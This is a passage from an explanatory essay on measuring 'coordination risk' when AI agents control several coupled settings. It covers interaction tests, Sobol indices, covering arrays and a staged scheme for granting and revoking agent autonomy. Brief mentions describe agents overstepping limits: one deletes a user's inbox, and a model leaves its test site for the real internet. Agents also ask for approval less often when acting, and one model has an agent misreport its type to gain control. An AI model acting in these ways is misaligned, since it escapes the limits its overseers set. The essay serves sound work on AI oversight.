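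Combining both ideas gives the best result in their model. A person picks the two attributes where a trade would add the most value, lets the agent adjust only those, and then picks again. In the example, the agent would first trade revenue against diversity, moving both to 5 and raising the true value from 16 to 18. It would then do the same with quality and well-being, raising the value to the maximum of 20.

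An agent that adjusts only two attributes at a time can therefore reach the best outcome without controlling all four together. But the proof requires smooth trade-offs with no traps. In the previous section's example of a full database, where the website could add servers only if it also cut connections, an agent limited to the wrong pair of settings would stay stuck.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI found the same rise and fall in language models. They trained the models to score well on an imperfect proxy for human preferences and used a separate model to represent the true preferences. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the separate model's score rose and then fell. The experiment supports Russell's warning, but it didn't vary how many variables the models controlled, so it doesn't show that more variables make the problem worse.

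### Four rival criteria

The expected harm from an agent's mistakes is roughly

chance of failure × chance that nobody catches it in time × damage that remains

Task difficulty and the proposal's two measures are ways to estimate the first factor. Ease of checking and human approval affect the second, and severity and reversibility determine the third. The proposal therefore measures something different from reversibility, although reversibility may sometimes be the better guide to how much autonomy to grant.

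Severity, which aviation regulators use to certify aircraft systems, works better than dimension of control for an agent that controls only the dose from a hospital infusion pump. The agent has a dimension of control of one and no coupling, but it could kill a patient. However, if engineers rate the severity of each permission separately, they will miss the danger on the website from the first section, because each change is harmless alone.

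Reversibility is a better guide than the number of coupled variables when a coding agent edits fifty interdependent files in a test copy of a program. A programmer can restore all the files with one command, so a long series of joint trials would be unnecessary. However, actions that are reversible individually can be irreversible together. An agent that deletes one of two backups can restore it from the other, but if it has permission to delete either and deletes both, the data can't be recovered.

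Ease of checking explains why someone might let an agent work alone for weeks on a proof. It also helps predict where agents perform well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's latest tests, models were weaker at tasks that depend on judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. However, checks on separate parts can miss a conflict between them. Suppose an agent writes the staff rotas for two hospital wards. A manager can check either rota in a minute and find it correct, even though both rely on the same nurse on the same night.

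Approval for each kind of action would have protected Yue's inbox if the software had enforced it. This approach is also simple, because nobody has to count variables or measure coupling. But the total effect of many approved actions can be unacceptable. If a purchasing agent may place any order under £500 without asking, it can place forty orders of £450 and spend £18,000.

An organisation could fix all four criteria by applying them to combinations of actions. It could rate the severity of changing both website settings, or ask whether the agent could undo both deletions. With many permissions, though, there are too many combinations to examine, and a measure of coupling would help to choose which ones to check. The proposal gives coupling a larger role than this, and a simple count of variables doesn't help with the choice.

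### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers would have to vary difficulty, the number of variables and coupling separately to find out whether the proposal adds anything beyond a measure of difficulty. The 2026 controller benchmark described earlier varied the number of variables and coupling but didn't hold difficulty constant.

A new experiment could use simulated websites:

| What varies | Possible versions |
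|---|---|
| Difficulty | A skilled engineer needs 15 minutes, one hour or four hours |
| Number of variables | The agent changes two, four or eight settings |
| Coupling | The settings share no limit, a loose limit or a tight limit |

This gives 27 combinations. An agent might be more careful when more seems to be at risk, so a failure would cause the same simulated outage in all of them.

Keeping difficulty constant is the hardest part, because extra settings and shared limits usually lengthen a task. The researchers could compensate by making each setting harder to work out in the versions with fewer settings or no shared limit. They would then time engineers on every version and keep only the sets of tasks with matching times.

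They would also need to record how often the engineers fail. METR's human times come mainly from successful attempts. An engineer who overlooks a shared limit may finish quickly and break the website. An average of successful times would leave that attempt out, so a task with a danger that engineers easily miss could look easy.

The researchers would fit an equation such as

log-odds of failure = a + b log T + c log n + dK + eK log n

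T is the time an engineer takes, n is the number of settings, and K is the coupling strength. If the sceptic is right, c, d and e will be close to zero, and the equation will predict failures on new tasks no better than time alone. A positive c would support the proposal only weakly unless it were larger than the same agents' results on single settings predict. A positive d or e would support it more strongly, because agents would be failing coupled tasks more often than equally long uncoupled ones.

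Telling the agent about the shared limit in half the runs would show whether it fails because it doesn't notice the coupling or because it can't handle it. If the information prevented most of the failures, better documentation might work as well as restricting joint control.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) shows why each agent should attempt each task several times. Lee analysed 22 models on 108 tasks, with three runs per model-task pair. In 22.5% of pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others, which neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain. Successful runs kept closer to the tools that other models used when they succeeded, and Lee concludes that drifting away from those tools causes failure. But the difference in tool use became clear only about three-quarters of the way through the runs, so agents may have started trying unusual tools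 because they were already failing.

The experiment would also need about 680 independent runs in each group to reliably tell a 10% failure rate from a 15% one. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so researchers would need many different tasks and would have to time engineers on each one.

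## How could coordination risk be measured?

The experiment proposed in the previous section needs values for the number of settings, n, and the coupling strength, K. Researchers can choose both in a simulated website, but for an agent working on a real system, someone has to measure them and then find out how often joint control fails.

### Tools, parameters and reachable states

An agent's tools are the easiest thing to count, because its configuration lists them, but a single tool can be enough to change almost anything. A command shell, for example, runs whatever command the agent types. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* describes two tools that give an agent access to the internet company's whole programming interface. One searches the available operations and the other runs code that uses them. According to InfoQ (2026), the two tools together reach more than 2,500 endpoints, the addresses to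 which a program sends requests. If Cloudflare had offered each endpoint as a separate tool, the agent would have controlled the same things.

Broad tools are also popular. Stein found that tools for open-ended environments, such as a web browser, made up 14.3% of public agent tools but 45.4% of downloads. A rule that limited agents to five tools would give developers a reason to pick the five broadest.

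Parameters, the individual values an agent can set, are a better unit. The website agent from the first section has two, the number of servers and the number of connections per server. Counting parameters works less well for free text, such as a shell command or a configuration file, because it is one parameter that can cover many settings. The person counting has to list what the text can change. Nobody can complete that list for an unrestricted shell, so its count should be recorded as unknown.

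A third option is to count the states the agent can bring about. If the website agent may run 1 to 20 servers with 1 to 60 connections each, it can produce 1,200 combinations, of which 267 exceed the database's limit of 520. These figures describe the potential for failure better than a count of the two variables does. But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as settings are added. Ten settings with 60 values each have about 600 quadrillion combinations, and many of them may have the same effect.

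Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use a measure that counts only distinct outcomes. An agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the effective number of states it can bring about from where it is. It is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does. Formally,

C = max I(A; X′)

Here A is the agent's action, X′ is the state that follows, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action helps predict the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

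Jung and colleagues' example is a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. It has six possible actions, so it can carry out 216 different three-action sequences. In the states they plotted, its empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 natural-log units, which means the 216 sequences amounted to only about 5 to 16 distinct outcomes. Empowerment was higher near a waiting passenger, because the taxi could then do something new.

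In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use records of agents at work to estimate empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. The version with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Valid login entries scored 0.268 bits on average and invalid ones −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can.) Logging in gave the agent control of much more of the site without giving it a new tool, so a count of tools would have missed the change.

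The estimate can also mislead. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid tool calls that produced a variety of error messages. In another test, a model scored high on forum tasks because 40% of its runs had left the test site for the real internet. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion, since the model was failing its tasks, but the high score is a useful warning for anyone who wants to know what an agent can reach. A larger problem for setting permissions is that their version measures what an agent has done, so an agent that could delete a database but never has may score low.

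### Variables that always move together

Counting parameters overstates an agent's control if some of them can't change separately. The effective dimension counts only the independent choices. Suppose an agent edits a template that sets the number of connections on 12 servers at once. The effective dimension is 12 − 11 = 1, because eleven rules keep the other servers' settings equal to the first server's.

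A link between settings can also remove a danger. Suppose the software sets the number of connections per server by dividing 520 by the number of servers and rounding down. With 12 servers, each gets 43 connections, and with 15, each gets 34. Both settings still change, but the agent chooses only the number of servers and can't overload the database.

Some variables are only loosely linked. If every pair among n settings has the same correlation ρ, a common statistical measure called the participation ratio gives

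effective dimension = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For two settings, the effective number of independent settings is 2 when they are uncorrelated, 1.1 when their correlation is 0.9, and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. This number describes only past behaviour, so an agent that has always cut connections when it added servers may later raise both. When granting permissions, two settings should count as one only if the software enforces the link between them.

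### A formula based on dissimilarity

*Formalizing Autonomy and Complexity in Agentic Systems*, an essay from December 2025, proposes a single score for the complexity of an agent's decisions. It represents each variable in a decision as a list of numbers and calculates the average distance, h, between them. If the decision involves m variables, its difficulty is

D = 1 − exp(−mh/τ)

where τ is an adjustable scale. The score rises towards 1 as the variables become more numerous or less alike. The complexity of all the agent's decisions is the product of their difficulties:

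C = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

With τ = 10, the essay gives a coordination risk of 0.11 for a code-completion tool predicting the next line, which involves four similar variables (h = 0.3). Designing a login system involves ten varied ones (h = 0.7) and scores 0.50. The author admits to not checking all the arithmetic by hand, but these two results are correct.

The formula usefully includes both the number of variables and something about how they relate, but it measures their dissimilarity rather than their coupling. The number of servers and the number of connections per server are similar settings that can bring down a website together, while a thermostat and an email signature are very different and don't affect each other. Giving each server its own database would remove the danger without changing the score. Many variables in the essay's examples, such as users' needs, are also things an agent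 has to consider but can't set.

Multiplying the difficulties also means that each extra decision lowers the total, because every difficulty is below 1. Ten decisions as hard as designing the login system would score about 0.001, far below the score for completing one line of code. Using 1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)…(1 − Dₙ) instead would fix this by giving the ten decisions a score of 0.999, but it would still not measure coupling.

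### The interaction between two changes

Statisticians have a direct way to measure whether two changes affect each other. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, describe trials that give some patients treatment A, some treatment B, some both and some neither. On the simplest scale, the interaction is

I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

where y₁₁ is the outcome with both treatments, y₁₀ with A only, y₀₁ with B only and y₀₀ with neither. If the effect of A is the same with or without B, the interaction is zero.

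For the website, let y be 1 if visitors get errors and 0 if they don't. The agent starts from 10 servers with 40 connections each.

| Changes | Neither | Servers only | Connections only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 12 servers and 50 connections, shared database | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, separate databases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 15 servers and 34 connections, shared database | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

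The last row is the earlier case in which joint control helped. The settings in the first and last rows are strongly coupled, but their interactions average zero. An average over many pairs can therefore hide both dangers and benefits.

The result also depends on which outcome the engineer records. If y is the total number of connections, the interaction for the first row is 600 − 480 − 500 + 400 = 20, which is small. But connection counts are more useful than a record of failures, because an engineer who knew the database's limit would see that the two separate increases together push the total past it, and would foresee the failure without a joint test.

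Whether two changes interact also depends on the scale used. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time with neither change, 2% with one, 3% with the other and 4% with both. The changes add 1 and 2 percentage points separately and 3 together, so there is no interaction on the scale above. On a ratio scale, the changes double and triple the risk, so both together should raise it to 6%, and 4% looks like a protective effect. Walter and Belo point out that having no interaction on one scale implies having one on another. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* reports that leading epidemiologists find differences more meaningful than ratios for disease risk. Differences also suit decisions about permissions, because they give the number of extra failures to expect.

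Detecting an interaction between two changes takes about four times as many runs as detecting an effect of the same size from one change, if the runs are divided equally among the four conditions. Walter and Belo note that clinical trials are often too small to detect interactions.

### Sobol indices for many variables

Ten settings have 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, so measuring each interaction separately soon becomes impractical. Sobol indices summarise them. An engineer varies all the settings at random, independently of one another, and works out how much of the variation in the outcome, Y, each setting explains. For setting i, the first-order index is

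Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The numerator of the first-order index, Sᵢ, is the variance of the average outcome as setting i changes, with the average taken over the other settings. The total index, Tᵢ, also includes every interaction that involves setting i. Tᵢ − Sᵢ is therefore the part of the setting's influence that comes from interactions, as *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains.

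Suppose a simulator of the website flips one coin to decide whether to move to 12 servers and another to decide whether to move to 50 connections. A quarter of the runs fail, so the variance of the outcome is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. The failure rate is zero with 10 servers and 1/2 with 12. The variance of those two equally likely rates is 1/16, so S₁ is 1/16 ÷ 3/16 = 1/3. By symmetry S₂ is also 1/3, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 1/3. Each setting's total index includes the interaction, so it is 2/3, and the two totals add up to more than 1 because the interaction is counted in both.

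Sobol indices are shares of variation and shouldn't be read as levels of risk. If the simulator makes each change in only one run out of ten, the failure rate drops from 25% to 1%, but the interaction's share of the variance rises from 33% to 82%, even though the database is the same. The indices can therefore help an engineer choose which settings to test together, but they don't measure how dangerous the agent is. An agent also chooses its settings deliberately, so they won't vary independently as the method assumes.

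For d settings, there are 2ᵈ − 1 indices. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) notes that practitioners rarely estimate indices for groups of more than two settings. A setting's total index can show that it takes part in larger interactions, but not which other settings are involved.

### Covering arrays

Software testers usually want to find dangerous combinations, and don't need to explain all the variation. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe how to do this with few tests. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every possible setting of every group of t variables at least once. This one covers all pairs of three website settings:

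| Test | Servers | Connections per server | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | Off |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | On |
| 3 | 12 | 40 | On |
| 4 | 12 | 50 | Off |

Four tests are enough, although the settings have eight combinations. Test 4 reveals the overloaded database but not the cause, because "12 servers with the cache off" and "50 connections with the cache off" also appear only in that test. If the failure happened only with the cache on, all four tests would pass.

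The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of settings. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline, that are each on or off. Testing every combination of the ten takes 1,024 tests. The effects form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight on-off combinations, which makes 960 three-way combinations to cover. Each test covers one combination from every group, and a well-chosen set of 13 tests covers all 960. With 34 on-off switches, covering every three-way combination takes 33 tests, while testing every full combination takes about 17 billion.

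In general, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of variables and v is the number of values each can take. Extra variables are therefore cheap, while covering larger groups is expensive. An earlier article of the same name by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) gives figures for variables with five values each:

| Variables | Size of group covered | Tests |
|---|---|---|
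| 20 | 3 | 444 |
| 20 | 4 | 3,019 |
| 30 | 4 | 3,749 |

For an agent, each switch could be a permission that is on or off. Thirteen configurations would then include every three-way combination of ten permissions. Agents behave differently from run to run, so each configuration would need many runs. At 100 runs each, the thirteen configurations would take 1,300 runs, compared with 102,400 for all 1,024 possible configurations. One weakness is that the array would guarantee only that the agent has each combination available, so testers would have to check the logs to see which ones it used.

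Researchers already apply these methods to AI models, including language models (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, 2025). *TestifAI* (2026) points out that earlier work of this kind on deep learning aimed to cover many combinations but didn't predict how the interactions would affect a model's behaviour.

### How many factors does a failure need?

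A covering array for groups of three will find a failure that depends on four factors only by luck, so testers need to know how large the groups should be. NIST researchers began investigating this in 1999. Kuhn and colleagues report the percentage of failures in six kinds of system that involved no more than a given number of factors:

| System | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
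|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance software, while those in the other systems arose naturally. In the five systems with complete figures, between 32% and 83% of failures needed at least two factors, which is a strong argument against testing one setting at a time. Testing pairs isn't enough either, since up to 47% of failures needed three or more factors. But NIST says it has never seen a failure that involved more than six.

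This pattern suggests measuring coupling rather than counting variables. A program with a hundred settings may fail because of only two or three of them, and the task is to find which ones. More settings make that search longer, since a hundred settings form 4,950 pairs, but most of those pairs may be harmless.

In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive". It covers only failures that somebody found, and failures that need many factors are the hardest to find. The systems were also ordinary programs, whereas an agent's mistakes can depend on everything that happened earlier in a session, which may involve far more than six factors.

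### A formula for coordination risk

Interactions, Sobol indices and covering arrays mostly describe the system that an agent works on. Coordination risk also depends on how well the agent handles that system. It can be defined as

coordination risk = F − [1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)]

F is the measured failure rate when the agent controls all n variables together, and rᵢ is its failure rate when it controls only variable i and the rest stay at their normal values. The part in square brackets is the failure rate expected if the separate failures are independent and nothing else goes wrong. This formula is a proposal, not an established measure, though it combines the standard ideas of interaction between changes and reliability of independent parts.

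Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time with the first variable, 2% with the second and 2% with the third. The expected joint failure rate is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.049, or 4.9%

If the agent fails in 12% of joint trials, the coordination risk is about 7 percentage points. The separate tests would then have predicted fewer than half of its failures under joint control.

In this example, a joint failure rate of 12% shows coordination risk whether or not the separate failures are independent. Those failures could produce a rate of at most 5%, if they never happened together, so joint control must have caused the rest. A measured rate of 4.9% would suggest no coordination risk if the failures were assumed to be independent. But if they always coincided, they would produce a rate of only 2%, and joint control would have caused the other 2.9 points.

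Some failures may have nothing to do with the agent's changes. If the system fails 0.5% of the time when the agent changes nothing, each separate rate includes that 0.5%, so the formula counts it three times. Counting it once lowers the expected rate from 4.9% to 4.0% and raises the coordination risk to 8 points. Testers should also measure the failure rate with no changes.

With 100 runs for each variable and 100 joint runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 7 points would be about −1 to 15, so the testers couldn't rule out zero. With 500 runs of each kind, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 10.

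A positive result can come from coupling between the variables, from the agent handling each variable worse when it has several, or from both. Testers can separate these causes if they can remove the coupling, for example by giving each server its own database, and then repeat the joint trials. If the failure rate fell from 12% to 7%, about 5 points of the coordination risk would come from coupling and about 2 from having more to handle. Better documentation or a cap on the shared resource might reduce the risk from coupling, but probably not the risk from having more to handle.

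For the six-variable tasks in the controller benchmark described earlier, the formula gives about 7 points for GLM-5.2, 19 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −15 for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen's value is negative because it failed less often than expected from its one-variable results, but it still failed more than two thirds of the tasks. Coordination risk therefore can't replace the joint failure rate, and neither figure measures how much damage a failure does.

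### What can make the measurement wrong

Hidden variables can create a false coordination risk or conceal a real one. If the testers ran the separate trials at night and the joint trials in the daytime, heavier traffic could explain the difference. Running the trials in random order would prevent this, but it wouldn't reveal a reporting program that opened 60 connections to the same database every Monday if all the trials took place on other days. Twelve servers with 40 connections each would pass every test with 480 connections, then fail on Monday with 540. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* describes a similar problem in medicine, where investigators often can't identify all the processes behind a disease.

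Measuring rare failures takes many trials. If an agent completes 300 joint runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Recording near misses, such as how close a database came to its limit, gives much more information per run, but only about dangers that somebody has thought of.

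The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. Kuhn and colleagues note that when an application gains many new users, parts that have worked for months can suddenly fail because those users bring untried combinations of values. If an administrator lowered the database's limit from 520 to 490, moving to 50 connections per server would fail even without any other change. A new version of the model could change every rate in the formula, even if the website stayed the same.

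Agents can also create links that didn't exist during testing. Suppose each server has its own database, and trials show no coordination risk. The agent then writes a script that copies every database to one shared backup each minute. The databases now compete for the backup's capacity, so the earlier trials no longer describe the system. Agents also increasingly help build the tools other agents use. According to Stein, the share of new tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents) with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

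Testers can catch some of these changes by comparing what the agent alters in use with the list of variables from the trials. If the agent has changed something that isn't on the list, the measured coordination risk doesn't cover what it is doing. This check won't detect a new link between two listed variables, such as the shared backup, unless the script itself counts as a change.

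## What would a staged scheme look like, and where could it fail?

A company that can measure coordination risk could use those measurements to decide when an agent may control more variables. No published scheme appears to do this. The hypothetical scheme below combines the measures from the previous section with published rules for promoting agents, and its numbers are only examples.

### Sorting the settings

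Suppose that a company eventually wants its website agent to manage four settings:

- the number of servers, now 10
- the number of database connections each server keeps open, now 40
- the cache lifetime, which is how long the site reuses a stored copy of a page, now 5 minutes
- backup retention, which is how long the company keeps old backups on a separate storage system, now 14 days

An engineer lists everything the agent's tools can change and removes any tool that can change something other than the four settings. For each of the six pairs of settings, the engineer then tests a copy of the website with neither setting changed, each changed alone, and both changed together, recording errors, response times and total connections. The engineer links two settings if the effect of one depends on the other, if they use the same limited resource, or if the engineer is unsure about the pair.

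Here, the servers and connections share the database's limit of 520. The cache lifetime is linked to both, since a shorter lifetime sends more requests to the database. Backup retention is not linked to any of the others.

### Four stages for the website agent

In the table, a run is one attempt at a realistic job, such as preparing the site for a sale. A run is clean if visitors get no errors and the agent stays within its limits.

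| Stage | Size and speed of changes | Evidence required first | Triggers for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One setting: servers | 10 to 12 servers, one step every ten minutes | 300 clean runs | A failure, or an attempt to change a locked setting |
| 2. Uncoupled set: backup retention as well | 14 to 30 days, one day at a time, never shorter | 300 clean runs for retention alone, then 300 for both | As above, or a sign that one setting affects the other |
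| 3. Coupled pair: connections as well | 10 to 15 servers and 34 to 50 connections, one change every ten minutes | 300 clean runs for connections alone, then 300 for all three settings | As above, or more than 510 connections in total |
| 4. Larger group: cache lifetime as well | 2 to 10 minutes, one minute at a time | 300 clean runs for the cache alone, then 300 for all four settings | As above, or pages that load too slowly |

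If an agent has passed separate tests for servers and connections but not the joint test, the software locks one setting until the other is back at its normal value. This prevents the agent from combining the two changes by making them on different days.

The joint runs at stage 2 test whether the agent performs worse when it has to handle more variables at once. Some models did in the controller benchmark, even when the variables were independent. The agent may lengthen backup retention but not shorten it, because shortening it would delete backups.

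At stage 3, the agent can change both settings together, which brings the danger and benefit described earlier. The order of its changes matters because, if it is moving to 15 servers with 34 connections each, adding all five servers before reducing the connections per server would temporarily require 600 connections. If some joint runs fail, the coordination-risk formula shows how many of those failures the separate tests would have predicted.

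At stage 4, one setting can be safe only because of the values of the other two settings. Fifteen servers with 34 connections each may cope well while the site reuses stored pages for ten minutes, then slow down when the agent shortens that time to two minutes.

### A limit that can replace a stage

Before the stage 3 trials, an engineer could program the software to reject any change that would bring the total above 520 connections. If an overload is the only serious danger in combining the two settings, the company can skip the stage. The agent may still choose badly, but the software will reject the change and the site will stay up.

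The limit has to match the real system. On Mondays, when the reporting program from the previous section uses 60 connections, a limit of 520 would still allow an overload. The software should count the connections in use or reserve 60 for the reporting program.

The software also has to check the limit when a change takes effect. Shajari describes a trading agent whose approved order waits in a queue while new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects the order because its number is out of date. Similarly, a change to 50 connections that was safe with 10 servers should fail the check if there are 12 by the time it runs.

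### What 300 clean runs show

If an agent fails in a fraction ε of its runs, independently, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)ᴺ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a record less than 5% of the time, which is what it means to bound the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many clean runs an agent needs before it can act unattended. The table gives the paper's figures and suggested uses, with a row added for the website agent.

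| Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Reading, documentation and tests |
| 5% | 59 | Ordinary shell commands |
| 2% | 149 | Changes to business logic, merging code |
| 1% | 299 | The website agent |
| 0.5% | 598 | A stricter standard that an operator might choose |

By comparison, the common rule of thumb of ten clean approvals leaves open a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

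In Taneja and Weber's system, a rejected action resets the agent's count of consecutive approvals to zero. They calculate that an agent exactly at the 2% limit would need 965 approvals on average to get 149 in a row, and treat this as the work required for promotion. The rule has a weakness, because if an agent may keep trying, even one that fails 1% of the time will eventually get 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average. The 95% confidence applies only to a single attempt of a length fixed in advance. A company that wants to tolerate one failure should plan 473 runs from the start.

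The runs must also be independent, so they need different traffic, starting settings and goals. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines evaluation results from AI developers. One developer counted repeated runs of a single task, and another counted tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used as the number of independent trials, and a reported failure rate of 0% is impossible to interpret without the number of trials.

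A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety when changes persist between attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that can do harm only by completing four steps in order. In testing, it failed all ten attempts at each step. The paper calculates, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of harm stays below 1% for at least 169 further attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. The website's settings persist in a similar way, so restoring the normal values every night would make dangerous combinations less likely to build up.

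These calculations assume that the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests, which the tests can't confirm. A person should therefore approve the agent's first live changes at each stage. A company that can tolerate only one failure a year may need a much stricter standard than 1%.

### Twenty settings

Testing each of the 190 pairs of twenty settings 300 times would take 57,000 runs, and doing the same for all 1,140 groups of three would take 342,000.

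Most of those runs are unnecessary. If the engineer has linked only 12 of the pairs, testing them takes 3,600 runs. A further 300 clean runs in which the agent manages all twenty settings would bound its overall failure rate below 1% under the test conditions. But those runs could easily miss a rare danger, because a combination that comes up once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300. Testers have to set up such combinations deliberately, which covering arrays let them do with few configurations.

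The company has to limit the rest by design. It can cap each shared resource, give settings separate resources or make changes easy to undo. It can also lock settings so that at most two linked ones differ from their normal values at once, which rules out untested groups of three. Like Meta's Rule of Two, this lock applies no matter how good the agent's record is.

Some actions should always need approval. Taneja and Weber's system sorts actions into 33 classes and never lets an agent earn the right to perform actions in 13 of them unattended, including deleting a repository and changing access rights. They argue that an agent's clean record doesn't make it possible to undo an unrecoverable action.

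### Promotion and demotion

Promotion should require a person's decision as well as a clean record, as it does in Weber and Taneja's earlier scheme. Their scheme also requires the correction rate to fall, but an agent that needs no corrections from the start can't meet that requirement, so a fixed threshold works better. They warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and recommend planting occasional checks to find out. Even with a careful reviewer, approved actions show only how often the agent fails under review, not how often it would fail once promotion removes that review.

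Demotion should be automatic. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, has five levels of autonomy and sets the evidence required for each. It demotes an agent when live results or repeated tests get worse, for example after a model upgrade. The website agent should also lose joint control when the system changes, such as when a new program starts using the database, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

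Returning an agent to an earlier stage can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Suppose the agent is running 15 servers with 34 connections each when a trigger sends it back to stage 2. If the software immediately restores the normal 40 connections per server, the total rises to 600 and overloads the database. The software has to remove at least two servers first. The company should test the return from each stage as well as the stage itself.

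### Published schemes

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from agents that only make recommendations to agents that act independently within set policies. An agent advances by showing that it is reliable and safe. Other proposals go into more detail about who should decide and what they should record.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR could issue. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The certifying body would then run its own private tests. To find the agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then add approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it succeeded often enough. This measures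 how much help the agent needs, not whether its permissions are safe together. A certificate for the staged scheme would also have to list the groups of settings that the agent had controlled in joint trials.

Authority tables are simpler. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, gives each security workflow a row that records:

- how independently the agent may take each kind of action
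- who is accountable
- where a person can approve, override or reverse an action
- what risk remains
- what would reopen the decision, and when it expires

An agent that removes phishing emails, for example, might read mailboxes freely but need approval to delete a message permanently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks and, for high-stakes ones, permissions that vary with the risk. Zeltser's table sets authority for one kind of action at a time, so it would need another column for actions that the agent is not allowed to combine.

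Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, gives an economic argument for staged autonomy. In Tian's model, an agent knows more than its designer about its own "type", a number that reflects its capability and how much it values control. The designer initially grants less control than it would if it knew the type, so that an agent with a high type gains less by pretending to have a lower one. In period t, the resulting reduction in control is

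c(1 − η₁)ρᵗ⁻¹

Here η₁ is the agent's initial type, between 0 and 1, c is a constant, and ρ measures how strongly the type persists from one period to the next. If ρ is 0.8, the reduction shrinks by a fifth each period and is about 13% of its original size by the tenth. The agent's control doesn't necessarily rise steadily, because its type also changes and the designer may not be able to offer incentives strong enough to make the agent use the control as intended.

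The model gives the staged scheme only limited support. The reduction fades because the agent's initial private information becomes less relevant, not because the agent has passed any tests. The model also treats control as a single quantity, so it doesn't distinguish controlling one setting from controlling ten.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

A company could avoid fixed stages if agents reliably asked for permission when they needed it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether a deleted file goes to the Trash or is gone for good. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model.

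However, all ten models asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging, but in only 4.2% when it received the same scenarios as tasks, with tools to carry them out. The reason is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways, but the gap makes an agent's answers about what it would do poor evidence for promoting it.

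The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy determined the right decision, with accuracy of at least 97%. A company should therefore write down which changes need approval and have software enforce the list where possible.

### Can an agent with too few settings do its job?

In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control systems known as cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety. It holds that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it faces. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

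V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, which can be measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. D stands for the disturbances, R for the controller's responses and E for the outcomes that remain. K is the variety that buffers absorb without any response from the controller.

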